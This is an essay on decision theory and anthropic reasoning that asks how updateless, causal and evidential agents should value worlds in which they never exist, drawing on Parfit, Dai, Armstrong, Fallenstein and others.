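Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, agreed that never existing wouldn't have been worse for anyone, but argued that causing a person to exist can still benefit that person. He began with a man who is dying painfully and has said his farewells. The man may decide that lingering on would be worse than dying. He can decide this by judging whether what lies ahead of him is better than nothing, without imagining what being dead is like. Parfit thought people could judge whole lives in the same way.

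On one view, coming to exist can be good for a person without being better for him, and how good it is depends on how good his life is. Parfit claimed only that this view was defensible. One objection is that we benefit someone only if we do what is better for him. Parfit answered that creating a person may be an exception, since we understand why the alternative wouldn't have been worse for him. He also asked whether someone who is glad that his life was saved just after it started must deny that he benefited from its having started. Parfit (2017) later called these gains "existential benefits" and gave them a place in his account of morality.

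A selfish agent could apply Parfit's view to the Prometheus problem by adding up its expected benefits. Worlds in which it never exists add nothing, because it isn't there to benefit, so this gives the formula that treats never existing as zero. If its life is good, the agent takes only Box B. But the agent might care more about avoiding losses than about collecting benefits. It loses nothing in worlds where it never exists. The only loss is the $100 that an existing person leaves in Box A, so an agent that counts losses takes both boxes. Parfit was writing about overpopulation, and his argument doesn't determine whether an agent should count benefits or losses when it chooses a policy.

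Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think that Broome's argument fails at its second step. In their view, "better for" is a relation between two states of affairs and a person, and it can hold only if all three exist. States of affairs are abstract, so they exist even if they never come about, but a person exists only if she is alive. So if a woman has a good life, it can be true that living is better for her than never existing, and therefore that never existing *is* worse for her. It doesn't follow that never existing *would have been* worse for her if she had never existed, because she would not have been there to stand in the relation. They suggest that Broome's step seems natural because people are used to comparing outcomes in which the person exists.

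Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also propose that one outcome is better for a person than another if her guardian angel, who cares only about her, would prefer it for her sake. The angel would prefer a good life for her to no life, and no life to a miserable one. The test doesn't require giving a person who never exists a level of welfare. The philosopher Melinda Roberts had proposed a level of zero, which they reject as nonsense because nobody is there to have it. They admit that the test may be circular, because preferring something for a person's sake might just mean preferring what is better for her.

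This gives a selfish agent a value for d. Never existing ranks below every life worth living and above every life not worth living, so it has the same utility as a life exactly on the boundary. This utility describes where never existing falls in the agent's ranking, so nobody has to experience nonexistence for it to have one. In the Prometheus problem, v then measures how far the agent's life is above the boundary, and an agent with a good life takes only Box B.

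But the comparison that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz defend holds only because the person exists, and an updateless agent is supposed to choose without relying on its own existence. A critic could say that the agent excludes its existence from its probabilities but then relies on it in its utility function. The best answer is probably that the agent needs only a preference for existing, which doesn't require that comparison to hold. Its decision procedure can rank existing above never existing in every world, including worlds where nobody runs it, just as it can prefer that strangers be happy in those worlds. *Glad to be alive* (2023) points to an ambiguity that helps here. A person who exists has standards for comparing the alternatives, even though those standards are absent from an alternative in which she never exists. An updateless agent can likewise use the standards in its utility function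 to evaluate both alternatives.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015) go further in *On the social and personal value of existence*, arguing that we can also regard never existing as worse for a potential person. Ingmar Persson holds a similar view, that people who never exist are merely possible beings for whom never existing is worse than having a good life. Bykvist and Campbell call this view seemingly paradoxical in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*.

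Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think that Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve treat persons as abstract objects, and reply that abstract objects have no bodies, can't be happy and can't make decisions. Anyone who accepts Fallenstein's l-zombie argument will hesitate to agree that abstract objects can't make decisions. But an l-zombie has no experiences that could go well or badly, so the argument doesn't support the idea that absent people miss anything. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept that Broome's argument fails if every possible world is real, because a person who is absent from one world still lives in another.

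Nebel, in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, explores a position between Broome's and theirs, that a miserable life may be worse for a person than never existing but a happy life is no better. A selfish agent with a happy life would then gain nothing from having been created, so it would take both of Prometheus's boxes. An agent whose life would be miserable even with the money would also take both, to make its own creation less likely. The asymmetry becomes awkward when an agent chooses from the prior, without knowing how its life will go. If existing would bring a 99% chance of happiness and a 1% chance of misery, and only the misery counts, the agent should prefer never to exist. Nebel tries to answer a similar objection, that the asymmetry makes it too hard to justify having children.

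Of these positions, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's is the most useful to a selfish agent that follows UDT, because it ranks never existing against every life. The main argument against it also seems to rule out too many comparisons. In *Comparing existence and non-existence*, Greaves and Cusbert (2021) argue that if merely possible people's lack of existence ruled out comparing a life with never existing, no world would be better than any other for anybody.

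### Impartial agents have the problem too

Impartial agents, like selfish ones, may need to decide whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. Many people think that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz consider two futures that contain entirely different people, one in which everybody has an excellent life and one in which everybody's life is hellish. If existing can't be better or worse for anyone than never existing, the excellent future isn't better for anybody, so an impartial agent that requires a better outcome to be better for someone has no reason to prefer it. Almost nobody would accept that result. An impartial agent can avoid it by valuing happiness whether or not it is better for anyone, or by accepting that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing.

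Accepting the comparison creates a different problem. Suppose one world contains 100 people with lives worth 90 each. In a second world, the same people have lives worth 91, and there are 100 more people with lives worth 10. If a good life is better for a person than never existing, the second world is better for everyone in it, so it seems to be the better world. A third world, where all 200 people have lives worth 55, seems better still, because welfare is shared equally and the total is slightly higher. An agent that accepts both steps prefers 200 people at 55 to 100 people at 90. If it repeats the argument, it will end up preferring a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz concede that some readers will see this as a reason to reject their view.

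An impartial agent also needs a way to value worlds in which it never exists, although its own absence needs no special treatment. If Omega's coin determined whether a small, happy population or a large one with mediocre lives came to exist, the agent couldn't use UDT to work out which to prefer.

### Not minding never having existed

HonoreDB noticed that some people would give none of these answers. *You're in Newcomb's Box* describes them as preferring not to cease existing but not minding if they had never existed. HonoreDB didn't share this attitude but thought the distinction was probably useful. The attitude is consistent with the view of Parfit, who grouped starting to exist with ceasing to exist because both happen to actual people, whereas never existing happens to nobody. A person can therefore dread death and be glad to have been born without thinking that never being born is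 bad for anyone.

This attitude is surprisingly hard to express as a utility. Setting v to zero, so that existing is worth nothing to the agent apart from the money, doesn't work. If Prometheus is right 90% of the time, taking only Box B is worth $90 and taking both boxes is worth $20. The agent still leaves $100 behind to make its own creation more likely, because it can't collect any money unless it exists.

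Someone who doesn't mind never having existed would judge a policy only by how good her life would be if she existed. This is the NBDT rule applied to selfish utilities, and it leads her to take both boxes. The red button case is not an objection to the rule here, because a purely selfish woman doesn't care about humanity's fate and has no reason to make the sacrifice that pressing the button requires.

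If an agent averages only over the worlds where she exists, her preferences don't fit any utility function. She is indifferent between a certain life worth 10 and a 1% chance of that life, where otherwise she never exists. Now suppose a fair coin will give her a life worth 11 on heads and a life worth 10 on tails, for an average of 10.5. Omega offers to replace the tails life with a 1% chance of it. This would raise her average to about 10.99, so she wants the exchange, even though she is indifferent between the tails life and a 1% chance of it. An agent that maximises expected utility can't behave like this, because replacing one prize with another of equal utility leaves the total unchanged.

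She can therefore keep her attitude only by giving up expected utility, at least where her own existence is at stake. Since UDT requires an agent to maximise expected utility, no choice of d can accommodate her. This is a problem for the theory if the attitude is as common as HonoreDB's remark suggests. But the exchange is a strange thing to want, and a person who thought about it might decide that she does mind a little.

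### Where selfish values come from

Most people would say they care more about themselves than about strangers. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai (2011) asks how a mind could acquire such values, given that nobody is born with a description of herself in her brain. He considers three ways to design a selfish agent.

One design cares about its own perceptions, as does AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that tries to maximise the reward it receives. Another has fixed preferences about the whole world, which include a detailed description of the agent written in at its creation. The third starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

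The agent with the built-in description can consistently favour itself because its preferences never change. The other two refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging because, once they have seen tails, the $10,000 would go to somebody who saw heads. Dai calls these two agents reflectively inconsistent, meaning that they would change how they make decisions if they could.

He gives a simpler example of the same problem in reply to a reader. Omega will copy an egoist who cares only about her own pleasure, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist has a ½ chance of becoming either one. The generous choice is worth ½ × 2 = 1 to her and the selfish one ½ × 1 = 0.5, so she hopes the copy who chooses will be generous. But once that copy knows which one she is, she takes the 1 unit for herself.

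Another reader thought that a person could be selfish without a detailed description of themselves. A file offset stored in a computer's memory picks out the right data as long as it stays on the same computer, and a brain could likewise contain a goal that refers to whoever has that brain. This may explain how people favour themselves in worlds that contain them, but it doesn't supply a value for d, because in a world without the agent such a goal refers to nobody. Dai's designs have the same problem, since such a world has no perceptions to score, nobody who fits the description, and nobody who has made the agent's observations.

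Dai then asks what a person should do if she discovers that her values have narrowed with each observation. She could freeze them as they are now, as an AI of that design would, or she could decide that the narrowing was a mistake and rewind them to an earlier state. If she rewinds them to before her first observation, she is no longer selfish. In the case where Omega tossed a coin before her conception, she refuses to pay the $100 if she freezes her values, because the stranger in the heads world has never seen what she has seen. If she rewinds them, she pays, because she once cared about the stranger as much as about anyone. Dai doesn't know which she should do. He also allows that she might keep her inconsistent way of deciding, because she values having a way of deciding that isn't too alien.

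Dai was still uncertain twelve years later, and was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists selfish values among the problems that UDT has brought to light. UDT avoids the inconsistency only by assuming that agents' values don't refer to "me" or "now", since such values change as agents learn who and where they are. An agent that follows UDT can favour one copy of itself over another, but only if it has done so from the start.

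But the inconsistency is less of a problem for worlds in which the agent never exists. The egoist exists before Omega copies her, so she can foresee that her future self will not do what she now wants. The woman whose conception depended on a coin did not exist before the toss and had no such opportunity. If she has cared only about worlds containing her for as long as she has existed, she has never had a reason to change what she cares about.

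### Caring less, but not nothing

An agent needn't choose between full concern for absent worlds and none. To put numbers on the partial concern that Dai suggested to Fallenstein, suppose a woman gives weight 1 to worlds that contain her, and weight w to worlds that don't. If the two kinds of world are equally probable, and a policy costs c in the first and produces a gain of g in the second, she should adopt it when

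½ × w × g > ½ × c,

or equivalently when w is greater than c/g. When she can pay $100 so that a stranger would have received $10,000, the threshold is 0.01. Dai's own example was a counterfactual mugging with a reward of only $101, where the threshold is about 0.99. A fully updateless agent pays in both cases, and an agent with no concern for the other world pays in neither. A person who gives it a weight of one half would pay for the $10,000 and refuse for the $101, which is probably closer to what most people would want to do.

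If the worlds aren't equally probable, the threshold also depends on the odds. In Fallenstein's biased-coin case, where heads has a probability of 0.001, B is better if w is greater than 0.001/0.999, or just over one thousandth, so an agent can be almost indifferent to the people in the tails world and still sacrifice humanity in the heads world for their sake.

In an ordinary mugging, partial concern brings back Dai's inconsistency. Before the coin lands, the agent has no reason to favour the tails world, so it expects to gain 50 cents from a policy of paying $100 on tails for a reward of $101 on heads. If it gives heads a weight of 0.9 after seeing tails, the expected value of paying is ½ × (0.9 × $101 − $100), or about −$4.55, so it refuses. Partial concern is easier to defend for worlds in which the agent never exists, because the agent can identify those worlds without observing anything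 and so can give them less weight from the start.

It still has a problem when a policy affects whether the agent exists. PBDT is the special case where w is zero, and with other low weights, as with PBDT, adding a constant to every utility can change which policy scores best. In the earlier story, the world is worth 10 with the agent in it and 12 without her. With a weight of one half, pressing the button that leads to her creation scores 10 and not pressing scores 6, so she presses. Subtracting 20 from both utilities changes the scores to −10 and −4, so she no longer presses.

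Dai's other suggestion avoids this. He proposed dividing an agent's values into a part about others, which stays updateless, and a part about itself, which changes as the agent observes things. If the agent instead keeps both parts fixed, it can value a world where it never exists at d plus w times the value of what happens to other people there. Adding a constant to either part then raises every policy's score by the same amount. But the formula still includes d, so an agent that cares somewhat about others must decide how bad it would be never to have existed.

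### Is this a dispute about rationality?

Fallenstein thinks it is coherent, though unlikely, for an agent to care nothing about worlds in which it never exists. If that's right, a woman who refuses to pay Omega for a stranger's sake may be neither irrational nor rejecting UDT, since she could be following it with selfish utilities. We can't tell from her choice alone whether she has updated on her existence or doesn't care about worlds without her.

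Parfit gives a reason not to revise such preferences. In another appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, he argues that several patterns of concern are no less rational than a bias in one's own favour, and that it isn't irrational to act on them even when doing so is worse for oneself. By that argument, neither an impartial woman who pays the $100 nor a selfish one who keeps it is irrational. Parfit also defends the view that what a person has most reason to do depends on what she wants now, after thinking clearly about the facts. On that view, a woman whose concern has narrowed over her life has no reason to widen it again unless she now wishes it were wider.

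But some people who refuse to pay aren't selfish. Suppose a woman has left all her money to strangers who will be born after her death, so she clearly cares about people in a world without her. She may still refuse to give Omega $100, reasoning that the coin landed tails and the stranger who would have received $10,000 on heads never had the chance. One of Dai's readers wondered whether people really have selfish values or just assume, falsely, that other people's experiences aren't as real as their own. Unless every possible world is real, this woman isn't making that mistake about the heads world. She disagrees with Fallenstein about whether to act on probabilities from before the toss. Changing d or w wouldn't settle that disagreement, because she already gives the stranger full weight.

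## Do rules for self-locating belief lead to the same choices?

An agent that treats its own existence as evidence has to decide how strong that evidence is. In most of the cases so far, each possible world contained either one person in the agent's position or none, so the agent could rule out the worlds with none. Philosophers disagree about what the agent should do when the remaining worlds contain different numbers of people in its position.

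Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one woman, and on tails it creates two, in separate rooms that look exactly alike. Everyone it creates knows this, but nobody can see how the coin landed. The story is a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes a woman once on heads and twice on tails, and drugs her between awakenings so that she forgets the earlier one. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets out the two most popular rules for what a newly created woman should believe:

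- The self-sampling assumption (SSA). She keeps the ordinary probability of every world she could be in, and reasons as if she were a random member of the observers who actually exist there. Both worlds contain someone like her, so heads keeps its probability of 1/2.
- The self-indication assumption (SIA). She reasons as if she were a random member of all the observers who might exist. She might be the one woman on heads or either of the two on tails, and each of the three has the same chance of existing, so heads gets 1/3. In general, SIA multiplies the prior probability of each world by the number of observers in her position, then rescales.

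Neither rule tells her what to do. Suppose each woman can pay £x for a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and each wants the total profit of everyone the machine creates to be as large as possible. On tails, two identical women will make the same choice. A woman who follows CDT counts only the ticket she buys herself. One who follows EDT counts both tickets, because her buying one is evidence that the other woman buys one too. The highest price she would pay depends on both her beliefs and her decision theory:

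| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 2/3 | 4/5 |

The prior expected value of a policy of buying is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 1.5x, which is positive when the price x is below 2/3. CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA both give this updateless answer. A woman who combines EDT with SIA counts the second ticket twice, once in her probabilities and once in the profit. She buys at a price of 75p and loses an average of 12.5p per toss. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) describes the same mistake in a choice between Left, which pays 5 on heads, and Right, which pays 2 at each of two awakenings on tails. From the prior, Left is worth 2.5 and Right 2, but an agent that combines EDT with SIA values them at 5/3 and 8/3 and chooses Right.

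### Betting without self-locating probabilities

Armstrong concludes that nobody can tell from an agent's bets alone which rule it uses for its beliefs, and proposes to do without such rules. His anthropic decision theory (ADT) uses only the probabilities an outsider would give to each world, the agent's utilities, and the connections between different agents' choices. He calls these connections linkings, and describes a linking as self-confirming if it comes true whenever the agents believe it. For the two women on tails, "We will both choose the same" is self-confirming, but "We will choose differently" isn't, because two identical women who believed it would still reason alike. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility without changing the outsider's probabilities. Armstrong describes ADT as the version of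 UDT and FDT for problems of this kind.

A woman who values the total welfare of everyone the machine creates pays up to 2/3, by the sum above. If she values their average welfare instead, the two profits on tails count as one, and buying is worth

½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x,

so she pays up to 1/2. The totaller bets as if she followed SIA and the averager as if she followed SSA, although they agree about every probability.

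The highest price the averager would pay also depends on whose welfare she averages. If she cares about n other people whom the bet doesn't affect, that price is 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n), which is 1/2 when there is nobody else, 4/7 when there is one other person, and close to 2/3 when there are many. SSA has a similar problem, since its probabilities depend on which observers an agent includes in her reference class, the group she imagines being a random member of. Armstrong suggests that this supposed paradox about belief corresponds to a familiar difficulty with valuing averages.

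In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the woman could commit to a price before she goes to sleep. The women the machine creates never had that chance. Armstrong fills this gap with the principle that a problem's history is irrelevant if the agents, choices, probabilities and payoffs are the same. He asks whether a woman who had forgotten her past would pay to be reminded of it before betting, and thinks she wouldn't. That is plausible for a bet on a coin, but those who refuse to lose their legs for having been created think it matters a great deal whether an agent existed in time to make a plan. They can reject the principle because it assumes the conclusion they dispute.

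### Two kinds of selfishness

It would be natural to expect a selfish woman to behave like the averager, since she gets at most one payout. Armstrong finds that it depends on what she means by "me". Call the two women the machine might create Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and suppose that on heads it is equally likely to create either. There are then three worlds, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. For Sleeping Beauty, buying a ticket is worth:

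| World | Prior | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

If Sleeping Beauty is physically selfish, she cares only about this particular woman, so she ignores the heads world where only Snow White exists. Buying is worth ½ − ¾x to her, and she pays up to 2/3. If she is psychologically selfish, she cares about whoever exists on heads, because that person would have exactly her psychology. Buying is then worth ½ − x, and she pays up to 1/2.

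For the physically selfish woman, SIA is ordinary updating on the fact that this particular woman exists. If she eliminates the one world in which she is absent and rescales the remaining probabilities, 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails, she gets 1/3 and 2/3. She doesn't need to update, though, because her policy can't affect whether she exists, so the world without her makes no difference to her choice.

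On tails, each of the two women wants the profit for herself, so a shared earlier self couldn't simply commit them both to a common goal. Armstrong therefore needs a further principle, that agents should choose alike in any two problems with the same linked choices and the same payoffs to each agent. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object to building the linking into the problem. He also doubts that selfishness is a stable idea, because an agent that could change its definition of "me" would have a motive to do so.

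### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom devised a thought experiment that shows how strange SIA can seem. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities down to two theories, which are equally likely on the evidence. One implies that the universe contains a trillion observers, and the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run an experiment to test the theories when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. He argues that, under SIA, his own existence makes the larger universe a trillion trillion times more likely. He offers to bet at those odds, and would go on betting on the larger universe even if the experiment strongly favoured the smaller one.

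Armstrong points out that the philosopher's argument fails if each universe contains exactly one philosopher like him. He would be more likely to exist as some observer in the larger universe, but any given observer there would be less likely to be him, and the two effects cancel. So suppose there is one such philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger.

Under ADT, the philosopher bets on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one if he wants everybody's total winnings to be as large as possible. He needn't believe that the larger universe is more likely, because a trillion trillion philosophers win if he is right and only one loses if he is wrong. If the experiment then favours the smaller universe by a million to one, he still accepts odds of a million trillion to one on the larger. Anyone who finds this absurd is objecting to letting enormous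 stakes outweigh small probabilities, which is a problem for expected utility generally.

Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher will bet only at even odds, because he doesn't care what the others win. By the paper's earlier analysis, that is true only if he is psychologically selfish. A physically selfish philosopher cares about one man, who certainly exists in the larger universe. If each of the trillion trillion people is equally likely to be the one who exists in the smaller universe, that man has only one chance in a trillion trillion of existing there. The philosopher therefore accepts the presumptuous odds too, because if the universe is small, the person who loses the money is almost certainly somebody else. ADT explains the presumptuous philosopher's behaviour without any strange beliefs, but a physically selfish philosopher still makes the strange bets.

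The smaller universe keeps its full prior probability throughout. It matters less to the altruist because fewer people there can lose, and less to the physically selfish man because he is usually absent from it. A universe with no philosophers would not affect either calculation, since nobody there could place the bet. But if somebody there acted on a forecast of how the philosophers would have bet, UDT would count that universe at its full prior probability. SIA and SSA would still leave it out because they consider only worlds that an observer might be in.

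Valuing averages can also lead an agent to bet oddly, as if she expected humanity to die out soon, even when she thinks survival is just as likely. The Doomsday argument uses SSA to conclude that humanity will probably die out soon, because a person is more likely to find herself among the first hundred billion humans if there will never be many more. Suppose an averager gives humanity an even chance of surviving, and that a trillion people will live in all if it does, but only 100 billion if it doesn't. She can choose a ticket that pays £1 if humanity survives, or one that pays £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. The coin ticket is worth 5.5 times as much to her, because half of its payouts come in the smaller population, where £1 raises the average ten times as much.

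### Where causal reasoning meets UDT

The example of the women's ticket prices suggested that an agent can update on its existence, follow CDT, and still do what an updateless agent does. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) proves this for a large class of problems. A memoryless Cartesian environment is a set of states. In each state the agent sees something and acts, and its action leads to another state, possibly at random, until the process ends. Each possible ending has a fixed utility. The agent remembers nothing, so its policy can depend only on what it sees now, though it may randomize. The environment is Cartesian because the agent is separate from it and affects it only by acting.

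Suppose the agent follows a policy and sees o. Let n(s) be the expected number of times it visits state s, and let N be the sum of n(s) over all the states in which it sees o. SIA gives each of those states the probability n(s)/N. Let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of taking action a in s this once and following the policy afterwards. For a follower of CDT, the action is then worth

V(a) = Σ (n(s)/N) × Q(s, a).

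A policy is consistent with CDT and SIA if it only ever takes actions with the highest V. Taylor shows that the best policy from the prior always passes this test. Suppose it didn't, and the agent sometimes took a on seeing o although b had a higher V. Move a small probability ε from a to b. The policy's expected utility then changes by

ε × N × (V(b) − V(a)),

plus terms that involve ε² or higher powers. For a small enough ε those terms don't matter, so the change is a gain, and the original policy can't have been the best. A follower of CDT ignores the fact that its copies would switch too, but this does no harm to the argument, because the chance that two of them switch together is of the order of ε².

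Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had proved a similar result in 1997, in the paper that introduced the absent-minded driver. The driver passes two exits that look the same and can't remember whether he has already passed one. In *The absent-minded variations*, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest at p = 2/3. Under that policy he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so SIA gives them probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5. Leaving is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 2 at the first exit, if he follows the policy at the second, and 1 at the second, which gives 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Since neither is better, he has no reason to depart from the policy.

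The result also applies to Prometheus, provided he predicts by simulating each person and creates only those who take Box B alone. Under that policy, a woman facing the boxes is as likely to be in the simulation as outside it. Suppose she values existing at $1,000, apart from the money, and in the simulation cares about the person Prometheus would create as much as she does about herself. Taking only Box B is worth $1,100 either way. Taking both is worth nothing if she is in the simulation, because Prometheus then discards the blueprint, and $1,200 if she isn't, for an average of $600. She therefore takes only Box B, giving up the extra $100, even though she has updated on her existence and considers only what her act would cause.

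### Policies that pass the test and fail the agent

The converse of Taylor's theorem is false. The post *CDT=EDT=UDT* had treated the theories as nearly equivalent. In a comment on it, Dai changed the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both. The driver should always drive on. But suppose his policy is always to leave. He is then certain to be at the first exit, and if he drove on just this once, he would leave at the second and get 0. So he leaves for 1, and the bad policy passes the test. A similar problem arose in the button case, where an agent who updated and followed CDT could be held back by her own pessimistic prediction of what she would do.

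A follower of EDT avoids the driver's mistake because it assumes that it does the same thing at both exits. In a comment on Taylor's post, Oesterheld showed that EDT also permits the best policy if the agent uses a version of SSA that counts only people who see what it sees. But this agent still chooses its response to each observation separately, so its copies can fail to coordinate when they see different things, like the two in separate rooms who had to press different buttons. Dai therefore ranked UDT first, EDT with SSA second, and CDT with SIA third. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) prove the corresponding ordering in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. Every best policy is consistent with EDT and this kind of SSA, and every policy consistent with those is also consistent with CDT and SIA, but neither converse is true.

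The test also doesn't check choices in situations the agent never reaches under its policy. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) notes that these choices don't affect expected utility calculated from the prior, while an agent reasoning in such a situation would need beliefs about an impossible event. For the same reason, NBDT gave 0 ÷ 0 for an agent whose policy prevented it from ever existing. A policy under which nobody ever runs the agent passes the test automatically, even if existing would be much better.

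### Predictions that run nobody

Taylor assumes that Omega predicts the agent by running a copy of it. Without that assumption, the theorem doesn't cover the cases that started the dispute, in which the agent doesn't exist in some worlds. If Prometheus reads each blueprint without running anything, every woman who faces the boxes is real, and under CDT she takes both boxes however many such women SIA leads her to expect. Under the theorem, her choice matches UDT's because the simulation puts a copy of her in the world where she would otherwise not exist.

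Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether an agent could reason as though there were a copy even when there is none. A predictor who is right 75% of the time behaves just like one who tosses a coin, runs an exact simulation on tails, and guesses at random on heads. The agent can adopt the beliefs it would hold if it faced this imaginary predictor. Similarly, a Prometheus who is right 90% of the time behaves like one who simulates 80% of the people and guesses at random about the rest. A woman with a policy of taking only Box B would then give a probability of 8/17 to being the prediction. With the same values as before, taking only Box B is worth $1,100 to her and taking both is worth about $635, so she takes only Box B.

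Cooper and colleagues prove that beliefs of this kind, combined with CDT, permit the best policy whenever the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's probability of each action. If the behaviour varies continuously but not smoothly, a series of imaginary simulations can still approximate it. If it jumps, as it would if Prometheus created only people who were certain to take Box B alone, there may be no solution. They show that in some such problems, no reasonable rule for self-locating belief will always permit the best policy.

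Their own example also shows that a permitted policy can be a bad one. Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to testify against the other, and Theodora decides twice, forgetting the first time. In one version, Theodora's behaviour matches that of someone who simulates Dorothea three times, follows the majority 5/6 of the time, and otherwise does the opposite. Dorothea assigns a probability of 6/7 to being in one of Theodora's simulations. Her best policy, cooperating about 88% of the time, passes the test, but so do always defecting and her worst policy, cooperating about 36% of the time.

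These beliefs could yield the right choices even if nobody should hold them. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that is sure to act as the agent does, since only behaviour or function should matter. Someone who is certain that a crude prediction has no experiences like hers will think 8/17 is far too high as a degree of belief, but she can still use it to weight the prediction in her choice.

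### Observing that one exists

One proposed compromise is for an agent to be updateless about everything except its own existence. Nesov replied to this suggestion on LessWrong that an agent can't so easily observe its own existence. For an updateless agent's choices, a world exists in the relevant sense if what happens there affects how good a policy is. A world can meet that condition even if it contains only a prediction of the agent, but not if it could contain neither the agent nor any reasoning about it. To observe that it exists in this sense, the agent would have to learn something about the prior probability of its world. By the same standard, an agent in a world with a tiny prior probability should be able to observe that it hardly exists, even though it is there making observations.

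Nesov's definition is far from ordinary usage, and it doesn't show that a living person can be wrong when she thinks "I exist". But it makes the compromise harder to state. The agent might update on the fact that something is running its reasoning, but that is also true in a predictor's exact simulation. To update on being the physical person outside the simulation, it would need evidence that the simulation doesn't contain.

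## Is an agent bound by bargains that would have had to be struck before it existed?

An agent that is updateless about everything except its own existence keeps the bargains it could have planned for during its life, but not those it would have had to make before it existed. This is a natural place to draw the line because the best-known argument for UDT is about planning, and an agent cannot plan before it exists.

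Suppose an agent that updates learns that it will meet Nesov's mugger tomorrow. Today, before the coin toss, it values a policy of paying at $4,950 and a policy of refusing at $0, but it foresees that it will refuse if the coin lands tails. If it can rewrite its own decision procedure, it has good reason today to become an agent that pays. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls CDT and EDT dynamically inconsistent because their followers' plans conflict with their later choices in this way. An AI with this flaw would have an incentive to modify itself, which the entry describes as risky. In *Understanding Trust*, Abram Demski studies which properties an agent will keep over time when it can change them, and sketches some basic results for several versions of UDT.

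But the argument supports something narrower than UDT. An agent that rewrites itself at noon picks the policy that looks best given everything it knows at noon. It will pay on coins whose outcomes it learns later, but it has no reason to pay on a coin it has already seen. Armstrong (2017) points out in *Acausal trade* that a CDT agent would change itself even less. It will rewrite itself to take one box in Newcomb's problem if Omega makes its prediction after the change, and to take both if Omega has already made it. An agent that accepts FDT's view of how choices and predictions are connected would rewrite itself to take one box in both cases. But if an agent has known something from the start, it can't rewrite itself before learning it.

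### The blue sky

In 2010 Fallenstein argued that an agent shouldn't pay to honor bargains that would have had to be struck before it existed. In Fallenstein's example, Omega says that it tossed a coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Under a green sky, it would have given the agent $10,000 if it had predicted that she would pay $100 under a blue one. Everyone alive has always seen a blue sky, so for as long as the agent has existed, her evidence has implied that paying would cost her $100 and gain her nothing. If the wish to bind oneself in advance is the only reason to pay Omega in such cases, as Fallenstein then believed, nobody has a reason to pay in this one.

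This argument has a gap, which one of Fallenstein's readers later came close to pointing out. A person can know that the sky is blue without knowing whether Omega has attached the reward or the demand to blue. Suppose she thinks Omega is equally likely to have attached the reward to blue and the demand to green, or the reverse. Resolving to pay whenever Omega asks then has an expected value of $4,950 for her, even though she already knows the sky's colour.

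Her own existence is different because Omega can't reverse the offer. It can't ask her for $100 in a world where she never exists, so she can only be the one who pays. If Omega asked her for another $100 every week for sixty years based on the same toss, she would pay $312,000 and never collect anything. An agent that faced a new coin toss every week would collect about half the time.

Fallenstein gave up the 2010 view in 2014 because of the l-zombie argument and the red button. The button is the weaker reason. Suppose a woman does whatever she would have bound herself to do if she had considered the matter at the first moment of her life. If Omega froze her in 2014, she would have resolved not to press. If Omega built her with the button in her hand, her first moment is now, and she still doesn't press if she considers only what pressing would cause. So the button is not a problem for the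 2010 view when that view is combined with causal reasoning. The l-zombie argument is harder to answer, but it shows only that her choice would make a difference under a green sky. Someone who knows that the sky is blue can accept that and still ask why she should give up $100 to make that difference.

### Insurance that comes too late

Armstrong makes a similar case against what he calls universal, pre-existence trade agreements. An agent that honoured one would keep a deal that all possible agents would have made before knowing which of them would exist. He thinks the arguments for doing so resemble those for UDT and FDT but don't show that the agent profits, which is what made the UDT and FDT arguments persuasive.

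Armstrong's test is whether an agent would gain, at some moment of its actual life, by becoming the kind of agent that pays. Agents in Newcomb's problem would gain, and so would anyone who thinks about counterfactual muggings before meeting one. Armstrong expects any reasonable agent to change early. But he thinks an agent that first considers the matter when Omega tells it that the coin landed tails has been lucky and has no reason to undo its luck.

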